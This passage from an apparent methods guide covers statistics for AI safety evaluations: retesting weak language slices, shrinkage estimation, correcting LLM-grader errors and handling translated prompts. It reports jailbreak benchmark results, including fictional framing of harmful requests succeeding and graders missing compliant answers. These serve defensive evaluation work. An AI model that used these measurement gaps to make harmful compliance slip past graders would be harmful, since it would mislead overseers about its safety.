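With 16 failures, the evaluator can drop the claim that L fails 9% of the time, and even 8% looks unlikely. With 36, L is weak and the first estimate happened to be accurate. With 24, L is probably somewhat weak, but by about 2 points instead of 5, and the count falls short of the 27 failures that the follow-up plan required.

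The evaluator should fix the number of prompts and the threshold before the retest, and should not run another batch to settle a result like 24 failures. If L's true failure rate is 4% and the evaluator keeps drawing batches of 400 until one has at least 24 failures, the chance of a false confirmation within five batches is 16%.

The estimate should come from the fresh prompts alone. Adding the original 9 failures in 100 to 16 in 400 gives 5%, which brings back some of the bad luck that drew attention to L. (Shrinkage offers a way to use both sets.)

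Rerunning the original 100 prompts is not a substitute for testing new ones. If the search happened to draw unusually hard prompts in L, the model will fail on most of them again whether or not L is weak. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which measured how much four small models' refusals vary between reruns, found a single run 98.7% reliable when the models always chose their most likely next word, and 92.5% reliable across several levels of randomness.

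### Splitting the data

An evaluator who can't get new prompts can divide the existing ones before the search, look for weak slices in one part and test them on the other. The evaluator then has to correct only for the slices tested on the second part, no matter how many groups the search examined. Splitting the prompts reduces statistical power, since halving the invented evaluation would leave just 50 prompts in L for each step.

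*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses such a split to find how a change to a model alters its behaviour. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies from the old and new versions and proposes a difference between them. A second language model then scores how well replies to other prompts fit that description, without being told which version wrote each one. The procedure tests whether the scores separate the versions and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the proposals.

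In a comparison of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed on one set of prompts. A difference can pass without being large. Given one reply from each version, the scores ranked the two replies correctly 74% of the time on average, but only 59% of the time for the weakest proposal that passed. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

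A second dataset gives little protection against false patterns if the test on it is too easy to pass. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with no real patterns, using the same numbers of questions and properties as one of their benchmark audits. Their search selected at least one false pattern in 23% of simulations, and the check on the second part of the data reduced this only to 8.5%. The check requires a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction, but with about 30 questions on each side, chance produces such a gap roughly a fifth of the time. Selecting patterns with Benjamini-Hochberg before the same check lowered the rate to 1.4%.

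A random split can fail as a check when prompts share templates. Suppose L's 100 prompts come from ten templates, and all 9 failures come from one of them. If the evaluator splits the prompts at random, each half of 50 will probably have four or five failures, a rate of about 9%. The second half will then appear to confirm a weakness in L, although the model only has trouble with one template. If the evaluator keeps whole templates together, one half will have all 9 failures and the other will have none, which reveals the problem.

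For this reason, Pope and colleagues keep all replies to the same prompt on one side of the split. Prompts that share a template, and translations of the same prompt, should also stay together. New prompts can leak information too, because if an evaluator shows a language model the 9 failed prompts and asks for 400 more like them, the evaluator is testing close variants of those 9. The new prompts should come from the process that produced the original 100, using new templates and no information about which prompts failed.

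### Do the same slices come out twice?

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) ranked 158 prespecified groups of intensive-care patients by their vulnerability to disagreement between two models that predict death in hospital. The rankings from about 50,000 patients had a correlation of 0.032 with a ranking from a separate set of similar size, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Adu Bonsu concludes that such rankings provide only candidates for validation.

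That number probably overstates the instability, because the two rankings measured different things. The first combined the models' disagreement with the group's death rate, while the second used disagreement alone. Also, only 57 of the 156 groups had enough patients for adequate power. Nine groups had disagreement clearly above the minimum Adu Bonsu had set, and eight of them consisted of heart patients, so a broad pattern can be visible even when the exact order is mostly noise. The study measured disagreement between models, not failure by one of them, so it is only indirect evidence about weak slices.

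*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports much better stability for a method that looks for biases in hiring decisions. A language model rewrites job applications to vary one attribute at a time. Rewriting with three random seeds gave effects in the same direction for all nine attributes tested, and the estimates typically varied by only 0.64 percentage points. Each run used the same underlying applications, so this shows that the wording of the variations matters little, but not that the biases would appear in a new set of applications.

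### What people conclude from found slices

Someone usually has to interpret a found slice before anyone can retest it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, gave 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which an image-recognition model had often missed an object. Two search tools had selected some of the groups, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers tested each description on up to 40 matching images. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its average for that object.

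Students were right 35% of the time with random samples of errors, 49% with groups found by the tool PlaneSpot, and 73% with groups found by another tool, Domino. Only Domino was significantly better than the random samples. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups the tools found.

Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the student's description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall for the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the tools tend to select images the model got wrong. A tool can pick out the few photographs of snowy streets that the model got wrong, and a person will reasonably conclude that the model does poorly on snowy streets, even if it gets most of them right.

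In the more recent study, Stringham and colleagues took school subjects and mathematical skills on which a language model was wrong at least a third of the time, and checked whether four automated methods could rediscover them. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), asking a language model about the failed questions often scored close to 4, while a clustering method from earlier research never exceeded 3.25. These scores measure only how many known weaknesses a method recovers, so a method could score well while also proposing many weaknesses that don't exist.

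They also taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 became better at predicting when it would fail. But accuracy fell on four subjects, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. On moral scenarios, it fell from 64% to 12%. An evaluator who retests a found slice needs a precise rule for which prompts belong to it, fixed before seeing the new answers.

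### When it is cheap to run the test again

Schandelmaier and colleagues call attempts to replicate subgroup findings in medicine "extremely rare". The abstracts of 64 trials contained 117 subgroup claims, of which only 46 were supported by a significant interaction test. Researchers tried to confirm five of those 46 in later trials or pooled analyses, and none of the attempts succeeded. Five attempts are too few to estimate how many subgroup findings are false, but if half were real and every attempt could detect a real one, all five would fail only 3% of the time. The evidence for the 46 claims was also weak to begin with, since only 13 came from prespecified analyses and only one was adjusted for multiple testing.

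Schandelmaier and colleagues developed ICEMAN because most subgroup claims will never be replicated, so doctors have to judge them from the original trial. The sceptics' advice to disbelieve subgroup results also makes sense when replication is unlikely. An evaluator who can produce 400 new prompts in L and grade the answers in a day doesn't need to rely on ICEMAN or the sceptics' advice. For an ordinary language or topic slice, it is sensible to retest a surprising result, and a developer has little excuse for publishing one without doing so.

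A successful retest rules out chance but not a faulty measurement. In Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, Zeng and colleagues found a group of conversations where much weaker models ranked above GPT-4. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. New votes from the same users would probably have confirmed this apparent weakness.

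Some prompts also take a long time to write. If a biologist needs an hour to write and check each question about dangerous pathogens, 400 new questions take ten working weeks. In that case, it is better to set aside some of the original questions for confirmation before anyone searches the results. Rare failures are hard to confirm even when prompts take no effort to write. Distinguishing a slice that fails once in 10,000 answers from a known rate of once in 20,000 takes about 200,000 prompts, and someone has to check the few answers the grader flags as failures.

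With data from real users, an evaluator can't get more conversations from speakers of L on demand, and prompts written by a language model may not resemble what those speakers ask. The evaluator can search one month's conversations and test the findings on later ones, as long as the model being evaluated stays the same. But if speakers of L have 50 conversations a month with it, collecting 400 takes eight months, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

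## Estimating how weak a slice is

An evaluator who can't wait eight months for more conversations in L still has to estimate how often the model fails there. The observed 9% is probably too high, because L was singled out for having the worst result of twenty slices. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each slice's rate towards the overall rate, and does so more strongly for slices with less data.

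Failure rates measured on small slices are the least reliable. A slice with a true failure rate of 4% and only 25 prompts will show no failures 36% of the time, and a rate of 12% or more about 8% of the time. With 400 prompts, either result would be almost impossible. Small slices therefore tend to fill both ends of a ranking by observed failure rate. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) found this pattern in the death rates of 152 English hospital trusts, after a national newspaper had singled out hospitals for their mortality.

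Some organisations withhold results for small groups. According to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026), the main national assessment of American pupils publishes no estimate for groups of fewer than 62, a rule that mostly affects historically underrepresented groups. An AI evaluation with the same rule would leave out the languages it had tested least.

### The weight on a slice's own results

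Suppose the slices' true failure rates vary around their average with variance s², and sampling error adds a variance of d to each observed rate. The observed rates then have a total variance of s² + d, and only s² of it is real. If a slice's observed rate is some distance from the average, the share of that distance that is real will on average be

w = s² ÷ (s² + d)

so the estimate for the slice is

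w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average

The formula is exact if the true rates and the sampling errors both follow normal distributions. For L, the sampling variance at the overall rate of 4% is 4 × 96 ÷ 100 = 3.84 squared percentage points. If the true rates have a standard deviation (their "spread") of 2 points, then the weight is w = 4 ÷ (4 + 3.84) = 0.51, and L's 9% becomes 4 + 0.51 × 5 = 6.6%. The weight would be 0.21 with 25 prompts and 0.81 with 400.

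The answer depends heavily on the assumed spread. The last column gives the probability that L exceeds the 5% limit used earlier as an example.

| True spread between slices | Weight on L's own result | Estimate for L (95% interval) | Probability that L fails more than 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 0.21 | 5.0% (3.3% to 6.8%) | 51% |
| 2 points | 0.51 | 6.6% (3.8% to 9.3%) | 87% |
| 4 points | 0.81 | 8.0% (4.6% to 11.5%) | 96% |

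The evaluator can estimate the spread by subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the observed rates. A chi-squared statistic of 24, the typical value given earlier for the twenty slices, corresponds to an observed variance of about 4.9. Subtracting 3.8 leaves about 1, so the best estimate of the spread is 1 point, which puts the estimate of L's rate at 5.0%. But twenty slices are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and these data are compatible with anything from 0 to about 2.5 points. Results for the same slices on earlier models would help narrow that range.

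Using a single estimate of the spread is also risky. If the true spread were 1 point, the subtraction would give zero or less in about 28% of evaluations, and the formula would then assign every slice the overall 4%. A Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging over all plausible spreads.

When failures are rare, it is safer to calculate every slice's sampling variance from the overall failure rate than from the slice's own rate. Using L's own 9% instead of the overall 4% would give d = 8.2 and shrink L's estimate to 5.6%. A slice with no failures would get a sampling variance of zero, so the formula would leave its estimate at 0%.

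This approach comes from small area estimation, the branch of survey statistics that deals with places too small for their own data to be reliable. In 1979, Fay and Herriot wanted to estimate income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 people. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) recounts that they used a regression to predict each place's income from county income, tax returns and housing data, then shrank the survey result towards that prediction rather than the national average. The US Census Bureau adopted the method.

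An evaluator can do the same for L. If languages with machine-translated safety data fail 6% of the time on average, L's estimate should move towards 6% instead of 4%. With a spread of 2 points around that prediction, the estimate would be 7.5%.

### What the methods for AI borrow from

The methods now used for AI evaluations differ mainly in where they get the extra information. A mixed model is a regression that treats some terms, such as the difficulty of each question, as draws from a common distribution, and so shrinks their estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, applied mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimate for each language model therefore uses information about the questions from the other models' answers.

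Their distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also determines how much an evaluator should shrink an estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of the same kind. If the evaluator cared only about the 100 prompts in L, and the model always gave the same answers, the sampling variance would be zero and 9% would be exact. Shrinkage is useful because the evaluator wants to know how the model will perform on the prompts that speakers of L will write.

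NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, acknowledges that mixed models give narrower intervals only by making more assumptions. Mixed models also help evaluators separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. The AI models in the report averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies, but results varied more between questions on the tables and more between repeated attempts on the fallacies. If results in L varied as they did on the tables, an evaluator would learn more from new prompts than from rerunning old ones.

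The terms in a mixed model can also be slices or tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had the internet, on five tasks. It fitted models that treated the tasks separately and models that partially pooled them, and a partially pooled model did best in cross-validation. However, five tasks provide little information about how much the true effect varies between tasks.

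*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) estimates a slice's error rate partly from other slices that share an attribute with it. It treats the error rate for, say, women over 64 as the sum of an overall level, an effect of sex, an effect of age and an extra effect of that combination. To choose how much each kind of effect may vary, it minimises an approximation of the average error of its estimates, which it can calculate without knowing the true rates. For a slice of Swahili prompts about fraud, the method would draw on the other Swahili prompts and the other fraud prompts.

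SureMap can also use results from other organisations that test the same model. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, using results from the other places typically halved the error of the estimates, but increased it in two places. The organisations need to share only averages and counts for each group, not their users' data.

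### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, borrow from a cheap signal that exists for every case, including those nobody has graded. It could be another model's guess at the grade, or the share of earlier models that got a question right. The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of cases from each slice and grade them properly.
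2. Collect the cheap signal for every case, graded or not.
3. Correct each slice's average for the luck of the draw. If the sampled cases look easier than the whole slice according to the cheap signal, lower the average, by an amount that depends on how well the signal predicts the grades.
4. Shrink the corrected averages with the Fay-Herriot model, using each slice's average signal to predict its result. An extended version also shrinks related slices towards each other.
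5. Compare several versions by cross-validation and keep the one with the lowest estimated error.

They tested it on two datasets in which every case already had a grade, so they knew the true average for each slice. The table shows the results when they gave the method only a tenth of the grades.

| | Open LLM Leaderboard | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 9,324 test questions answered by Microsoft's Phi-4 | 68,371 chatbot responses rated by the users who received them |
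| Slices | 34 types of task | 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type |
| Grades used | 932, about 27 per slice | 6,837, about 108 per slice |
| Typical error, graded sample alone | 8.2 points of accuracy | 2.5 points on a 100-point scale |
| Typical error, best smoothed version | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| Share of 95% intervals containing the truth, before and after | 93.5% and 94.2% | 95.0% and 94.3% |

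On the leaderboard, smoothing reduced the error almost as much as grading twice as many questions, which would have cut it to 5.6 points. Smoothing also made the intervals narrower. In one PRISM sample, their average width fell from 10.5 points to 5.6. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth, was already good and hardly changed.

Most of this gain came from the cheap signal. Shrinkage towards the average reduced the leaderboard error only from 8.2 points to 8.0 on its own, probably because Phi-4's true accuracy differs so much between types of task that the formula gives each slice's own data a weight close to 1. Shrinkage alone would help more in the invented evaluation, where the true spread of 2 points is about as large as the sampling error. The typical error there would fall from 2.0 points to 1.4.

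Neither dataset resembles a safety test with rare failures. When all the sampled grades in a slice agreed, the estimated sampling variance was zero, and Kawano and colleagues excluded that slice from the results for that sample. They excluded fewer than one leaderboard slice per sample on average, but the same rule would exclude a third of slices if the failure rate were 4% and each slice had 27 prompts.

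### Why a biased sample defeats every method

All these methods assume the evaluator knows how likely each case was to be graded. Reviewers of real conversations often look at whatever a user complained about or a filter flagged, so nobody knows those probabilities.

Kawano and colleagues used PRISM to show the consequences. Its users were offered several responses and chose one to continue with. They rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rejected ones 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a rejected response was about twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, then analysed them as if they were random. The estimates were biased, and the bias persisted as the samples grew. The intervals therefore narrowed around the wrong value, and coverage fell well below 95%.

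A language model's predictions of users' ratings do not solve this problem, because they missed most of the difference that caused the bias. The model scored chosen responses only about 5 points above rejected ones, while users scored them 28 points above.

A safety team could make the same mistake. Suppose users complain about a fifth of conversations in L, and the model fails in 12% of those and 2% of the rest, for a true rate of 4%. If reviewers are twice as likely to read a conversation with a complaint, they will find failures in about 5.3% of what they read. After 400 conversations, the interval is 3.1% to 7.5%, which includes the true rate. After 10,000, it is 4.9% to 5.8%, which doesn't. Shrinkage can't correct this, because reviewers who work the same way in every language also bias the overall average. If the team records the probability of review, it can give conversations with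 complaints half the weight and recover the 4%. Otherwise, a few hundred conversations chosen at random will give a better estimate than 10,000 chosen this way.

### When shrinkage hides a weak slice

Even with a perfect sample, shrinkage can cause false reassurance. Khodak and colleagues warn that their own method is biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average across all slices, but less accurate for the slices that are really weak.

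Suppose nineteen slices fail 4% of the time and one fails 8%. The spread of the true rates is 0.9 points, so an evaluator who knew this spread exactly would give each slice's 100 prompts a weight of only 0.16. If the weak slice showed the expected 8 failures, its estimate would be 4.8%, with an interval of 3.2% to 6.4%. The evaluator would conclude that the weak slice was nearly average, even though it fails twice as often as the others.

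One safeguard is to publish the raw and shrunken values together. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for the forest plots of clinical trials. Its example is a lymphoma trial in which the new treatment cut the rate of progression or death by 34% overall. In low-risk patients, the rate was 17% higher on the new treatment, with an interval from 37% lower to 119% higher. Every shrunken estimate for this group showed a reduction, of between 11% and 32%. A benefit is more plausible, but readers should know that the group's raw estimate was in the opposite direction. They must still decide which value to act on.

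Grouping similar slices helps if they share the weakness. If several languages with machine-translated safety data all do badly, shrinking L's estimated weakness towards theirs keeps it high. If only L does badly, shrinking towards the group lowers the estimate, just as shrinking towards the overall average would.

Another approach replaces the normal distribution of true rates with a heavier-tailed one, which allows for a few slices far from the rest. A normal distribution gives the same weight to every slice of a given size, however extreme its result. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) studies a heavy-tailed alternative called the horseshoe, which shrinks ordinary results strongly and very extreme ones hardly at all. In data on lip cancer in Scottish districts, a method that smoothed each district towards its neighbours predicted best, but the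 horseshoe picked out exceptional districts that the smoothing had suppressed.

*A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (Chakraborty, Datta and Mandal, 2015) assumes that most areas have a small spread and a few have a large one. The model put about 7% of 3,141 American counties in the more variable group when applied to poverty data. It also protects the other estimates from the effect of a few extreme areas. Under a single normal distribution, those areas inflate the estimated spread, so every area's estimate is shrunk too little.

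A simple version of this idea works for the example with one weak slice. Suppose the evaluator correctly assumes that one slice in twenty fails 8% of the time and the rest fail 4% of the time.

| Estimate for the weak slice | 8 failures in 100 | 32 failures in 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw rate (95% interval) | 8.0% (4.1% to 15.0%) | 8.0% (5.7% to 11.1%) |
| Normal distribution (95% interval) | 4.8% (3.2% to 6.4%) | 5.8% (4.5% to 7.1%) |
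| Two kinds of slice | 4.8%, with a 21% chance that it is weak | 7.9%, with a 97% chance that it is weak |

With 400 prompts, the two-kinds model gets the rate almost exactly right, while the normal model still underestimates it and its interval excludes the true rate. With 100 prompts, both give 4.8%. Chakraborty and colleagues cite Bell and Huang for the reason, which is that no satisfactory estimate exists if an unusual area's own data are also very noisy.

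The simulations by Wolbers and colleagues fit this explanation. They included one subgroup in which the drug did nothing, about two standard errors from the overall effect. Shrinkage correctly identified it as the worst of 25 subgroups in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for the raw estimates. But the 95% intervals for that subgroup contained the truth only 73% to 93% of the time, and the horseshoe versions were at the low end of that range. Two standard errors is probably too little for heavy tails to make much difference. (The better identification would not carry over to the twenty equal slices, because giving every slice the same weight leaves their order unchanged.)

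The remaining safeguard is to base decisions on the upper end of the interval instead of the estimate. With one bad slice in twenty, this fails under the normal distribution, whose upper end is 6.4% for a slice that fails 8% of the time. It works with the two-kinds model even at 100 prompts, because a 21% chance that the slice fails 8% of the time puts the upper end at 8%. That chance is also well above the 1 in 11 given earlier as enough to justify a retest. For L, with 9 failures, the chance is 36%. (The 53% given earlier was for 9 or more failures, which is stronger evidence than exactly 9.)

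So if the evaluator suspects a single bad slice, the best choice is to use a heavy-tailed model, base the decision on the upper end of the interval, and report the raw rate alongside it. The intervals also need checking on data with known answers. In Yavuz and Kaplan's tests on school results, a standard small-area model gave narrow intervals that were "severely miscalibrated", while a version that let the amount of borrowing vary came close to the intended coverage.

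An evaluator can also choose not to borrow at all. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate rate for each prompt from repeated runs and calculates the probability that it exceeds a limit. Treating all rates as equally likely beforehand, the same calculation for L gives a 97% chance that it fails more than 5% of the time, compared with 51% to 96% in the earlier table. The method then chooses the next prompt to run by how much the result should reduce the remaining uncertainty. This reduced the number of runs by over 40% on two benchmarks for AI agents. Applied to slices, the method would first add prompts to those whose failure rates could be on either side of the limit.

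## Checking whether the grader or the prompts explain the gap

More prompts make the measured failure rate for L more precise, but that rate still depends on the grader and on the prompts the evaluator wrote. If the grader makes more mistakes in L, or the prompts in L are harder, a gap can remain statistically significant after correcting for twenty slices and reappear on fresh prompts, even though the model handles L as safely as any other language.

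### A grader that errs more in one slice

Suppose a model fails 4% of the time both in L and elsewhere, and the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 6% of safe answers in L and 1% elsewhere. Since 96% of answers are safe, the measured failure rate would be 4% + 0.06 × 96% ≈ 9.8% in L and 4% + 0.01 × 96% ≈ 5.0% elsewhere. A retest on 400 fresh prompts in L would produce about 39 flags, well above the 27 that the follow-up plan required, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model is weaker in L.

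In general,

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where s is the share of real failures that the grader catches and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Solving for the true rate gives (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and f estimated from answers that people have labelled.

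Comparing slices requires human labels from each slice separately. An evaluator who estimated f once, from equal numbers of safe answers in L and elsewhere, would get 3.5% and apply it to both.

| | L | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True failure rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Rate the grader reports | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Corrected with each slice's own f | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Corrected with the pooled f of 3.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |

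The uncorrected rates make L look twice as bad as the rest, and the pooled correction makes it look four times as bad.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same thing happening in real data when comparing two models instead of two slices. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of reference labels for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. A different method that used separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded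 the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model with an interval, and weakening the claim when s − f is low or differs between the models.

The formula isn't worth using for a slice as small as L. If the grader wrongly flagged 6 of 100 other answers in L that people had labelled safe, the corrected estimate for L's observed 9% would be 3.2%, with an interval from below zero to about 11%. Having a speaker of L read all 100 original answers is better, because reading only the 9 flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed failures. Even if the speaker also read a random 30 of the other 91 and found no failures, as many as 7 missed failures would still be plausible.

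In a larger evaluation, people can label a random sample from every slice. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers, balanced across languages, harm categories and models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) publishes its grader's false positive and false negative rates for each domain and model, so readers can check whether grader errors explain a gap.

### What the errors look like in practice

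In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), nine government AI safety bodies tested two models in ten languages and had people check the grader in each. The grader and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, but on no more than 5% in English. A disagreement rate isn't enough to correct the grader's scores, because it combines false alarms and misses. The disagreements also may not be about safety. In French, the grader and annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and disagreed more often about whether it was a refusal.

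The Japanese team published the full breakdown for 400 prompts. For one model, the annotators found 81 unacceptable answers, and the grader flagged 41 of them. For the other, they found 30, and the grader flagged 11. The grader raised no false alarms, so its errors were the reverse of those in the worked case. An evaluator who relied on it would have reported failure rates of 10% and 3% instead of 20% and 7.5%. Some false alarms may have gone uncounted, because the annotators could see the grader's labels and may have hesitated to overrule its flags. The team suggests hiding these labels in future.

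Human labels can also create a gap, because each language usually has its own annotators. In one case, the models gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to help an offender. Vij and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in content, so up to a fifth may come from the annotators. Having bilingual annotators label some answers in both languages would show how much stricter one team is than the other.

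### Answers that warn and then help

Disagreements in the joint test most often arose from answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The grader often accepted these answers, so its misses would be concentrated in slices where the model tends to answer this way.

In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight graders labelled the same 900 answers to disguised harmful requests as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small graders labelled most compliant answers as evasive, at rates that varied by attack type. A larger reference grader found 26 compliant answers to requests framed as fiction. Two of the small graders, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, labelled none of the 26 as compliant. An evaluator who used either one to compare attack types would conclude that fictional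 framing never works on this model.

Overall agreement doesn't reveal the problem. Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of a second set of 900 answers compliant, but it still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of them because most were plain refusals. Bin Safi recommends printing how often the grader used each label. A count of 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones is a reason to read the evasive ones. The correction formula doesn't help here. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a grader reports no failures, evaluators can't bound the true rate without human labels. Even the reference grader probably undercounted compliance. In a small human check, annotators put compliance at 27.1%, while the reference grader put it at 16.5% on the same answers.

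Other graders err in the opposite direction. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) found that some graders counted refusals or off-topic answers as successful attacks, and that changing only the grader moved one attack's reported success rate from 6% to 88%. The paper proposes a method in which a model guesses the request from the answer alone. The method then checks whether the guess matches the real request better than it matches a set of decoys. This cut the range from 82 percentage points to 12, but it misses harmful answers too incomplete to reveal the request.

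Requiring a single safe-or-unsafe label is part of the problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats refusal as only an intermediate signal, and separately scores whether an answer legitimises the harmful goal and whether it helps someone achieve it. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, adds a category for answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent or in the wrong language. Without this category, a model could appear safe in a language because it is barely able to produce coherent answers in it.

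How invalid answers are counted can matter more than the choice of grader. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the same answers from a Llama 3 model, about 315 in most languages. GPT-4o marked 34 Korean answers as unsafe and Claude marked 49, while their English counts were 9 and 8. In Swahili, GPT-4o marked 129 answers as unsafe and another 94 as invalid, so the failure rate is 41% if invalid answers stay in the total and 59% if they don't. English had no invalid answers, so its rate is 3% either way. The evaluator should decide before the run whether invalid answers count in the total.

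### Prompts that are not equally hard

A gap would appear even with a perfect grader if the prompts in L were harder. Suppose the 2,000 prompts in the invented evaluation include both direct requests and requests whose purpose is disguised, and L happens to contain more of the disguised ones.

| | Disguised prompts | Direct prompts | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 8 failures in 60 (13.3%) | 1 in 40 (2.5%) | 9 in 100 (9.0%) |
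| Elsewhere | 39 in 300 (13.0%) | 32 in 1,600 (2.0%) | 71 in 1,900 (3.7%) |

Within each prompt type, L is hardly worse than the other languages. The evaluator can reweight the other languages' results to match L's mix, which has 60% disguised prompts. Their failure rate becomes 0.6 × 13.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 8.6%, and the gap shrinks from 5.3 points to 0.4. The different mix is enough to explain the gap, but the interval around the remaining 0.4 points runs from about −6 to 6, so L may also have a weakness of its own.

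Reweighting L to match the other languages' mix of prompts is riskier than the reverse. L's rate would become 4.2%, but half of that would come from the only failure among its 40 direct prompts. Neither reweighting works if L contains a kind of prompt that the other languages lack. The evaluator should also reweight only by attributes that the model could not influence, for the reason given earlier about defining slices.

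A better design uses the same prompts in every language, as *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) did with 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. The topics were identical, so they can't explain the gap. But a program translated the prompts, and a grader with only a billion parameters labelled the answers. If that grader wrongly flagged about 9% of safe answers in the other languages and none in English, the result would look the same even if the model were equally safe in all six. Speakers of the five languages could test this by reading the 35 flagged answers.

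Poor translation can raise or lower the failure rate. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) attributes the low rates of harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu to garbled prompts, not to stronger safeguards. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that translation quality explained little of the safety gap across all prompts (a correlation of about −0.10). However, badly translated prompts were over-represented among those with the most extreme gaps. In a slice where the finding rests entirely on 9 failures, a few bad translations could change the result substantially.

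An accurate translation can still change what a prompt tests. One prompt in the joint exercise asked about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator judged answers in the context of Canada, where that copyright had expired, so there was nothing to infringe.

Translation can also help to find the cause of a gap. If the model fails on the same prompts in English, the prompts themselves are hard. If the grader rates the answers in L as safe once they are translated into English, the grader is the more likely cause. *Minionese* (2026) routinely translates answers into English before grading because its grader is less reliable in other languages. But a translation may also tidy up an incoherent answer or lose a harmful detail, so these checks can give a reason to consult a speaker of L but can't replace one.

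### Which prompts survive translation

Discarding bad translations can also leave a set of prompts that is easier or harder than the full set. Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with *M3Kang*, a benchmark of 1,747 problems from a school mathematics contest, machine-translated into 108 languages. They had several programs translate each problem back and measured how much of the original wording returned. If even the best score was below a set threshold, they dropped the problem in that language. This left 1,575 problems in Swahili and only 410 in Lingala.

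Torres-Camps and colleagues used the English versions to check whether the problems that survived translation were comparable. For each language in their experiments, they compared each model's English accuracy on the surviving problems with its English accuracy on all 1,747. Since both scores are for English, a difference can only come from which problems survived. The most capable models showed significant differences for Lingala, Tsonga, Estonian and Lithuanian, so the researchers left those four out of the comparison between languages and kept the other 12.

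The test is clever and easy to run, but passing it doesn't prove that a subset is comparable, because a non-significant difference may still be large enough to matter. To compare English with one other language, the evaluator can use the problems that survive in both languages and skip the test. The test is useful for comparing many languages at once, since few problems may survive in all of them.

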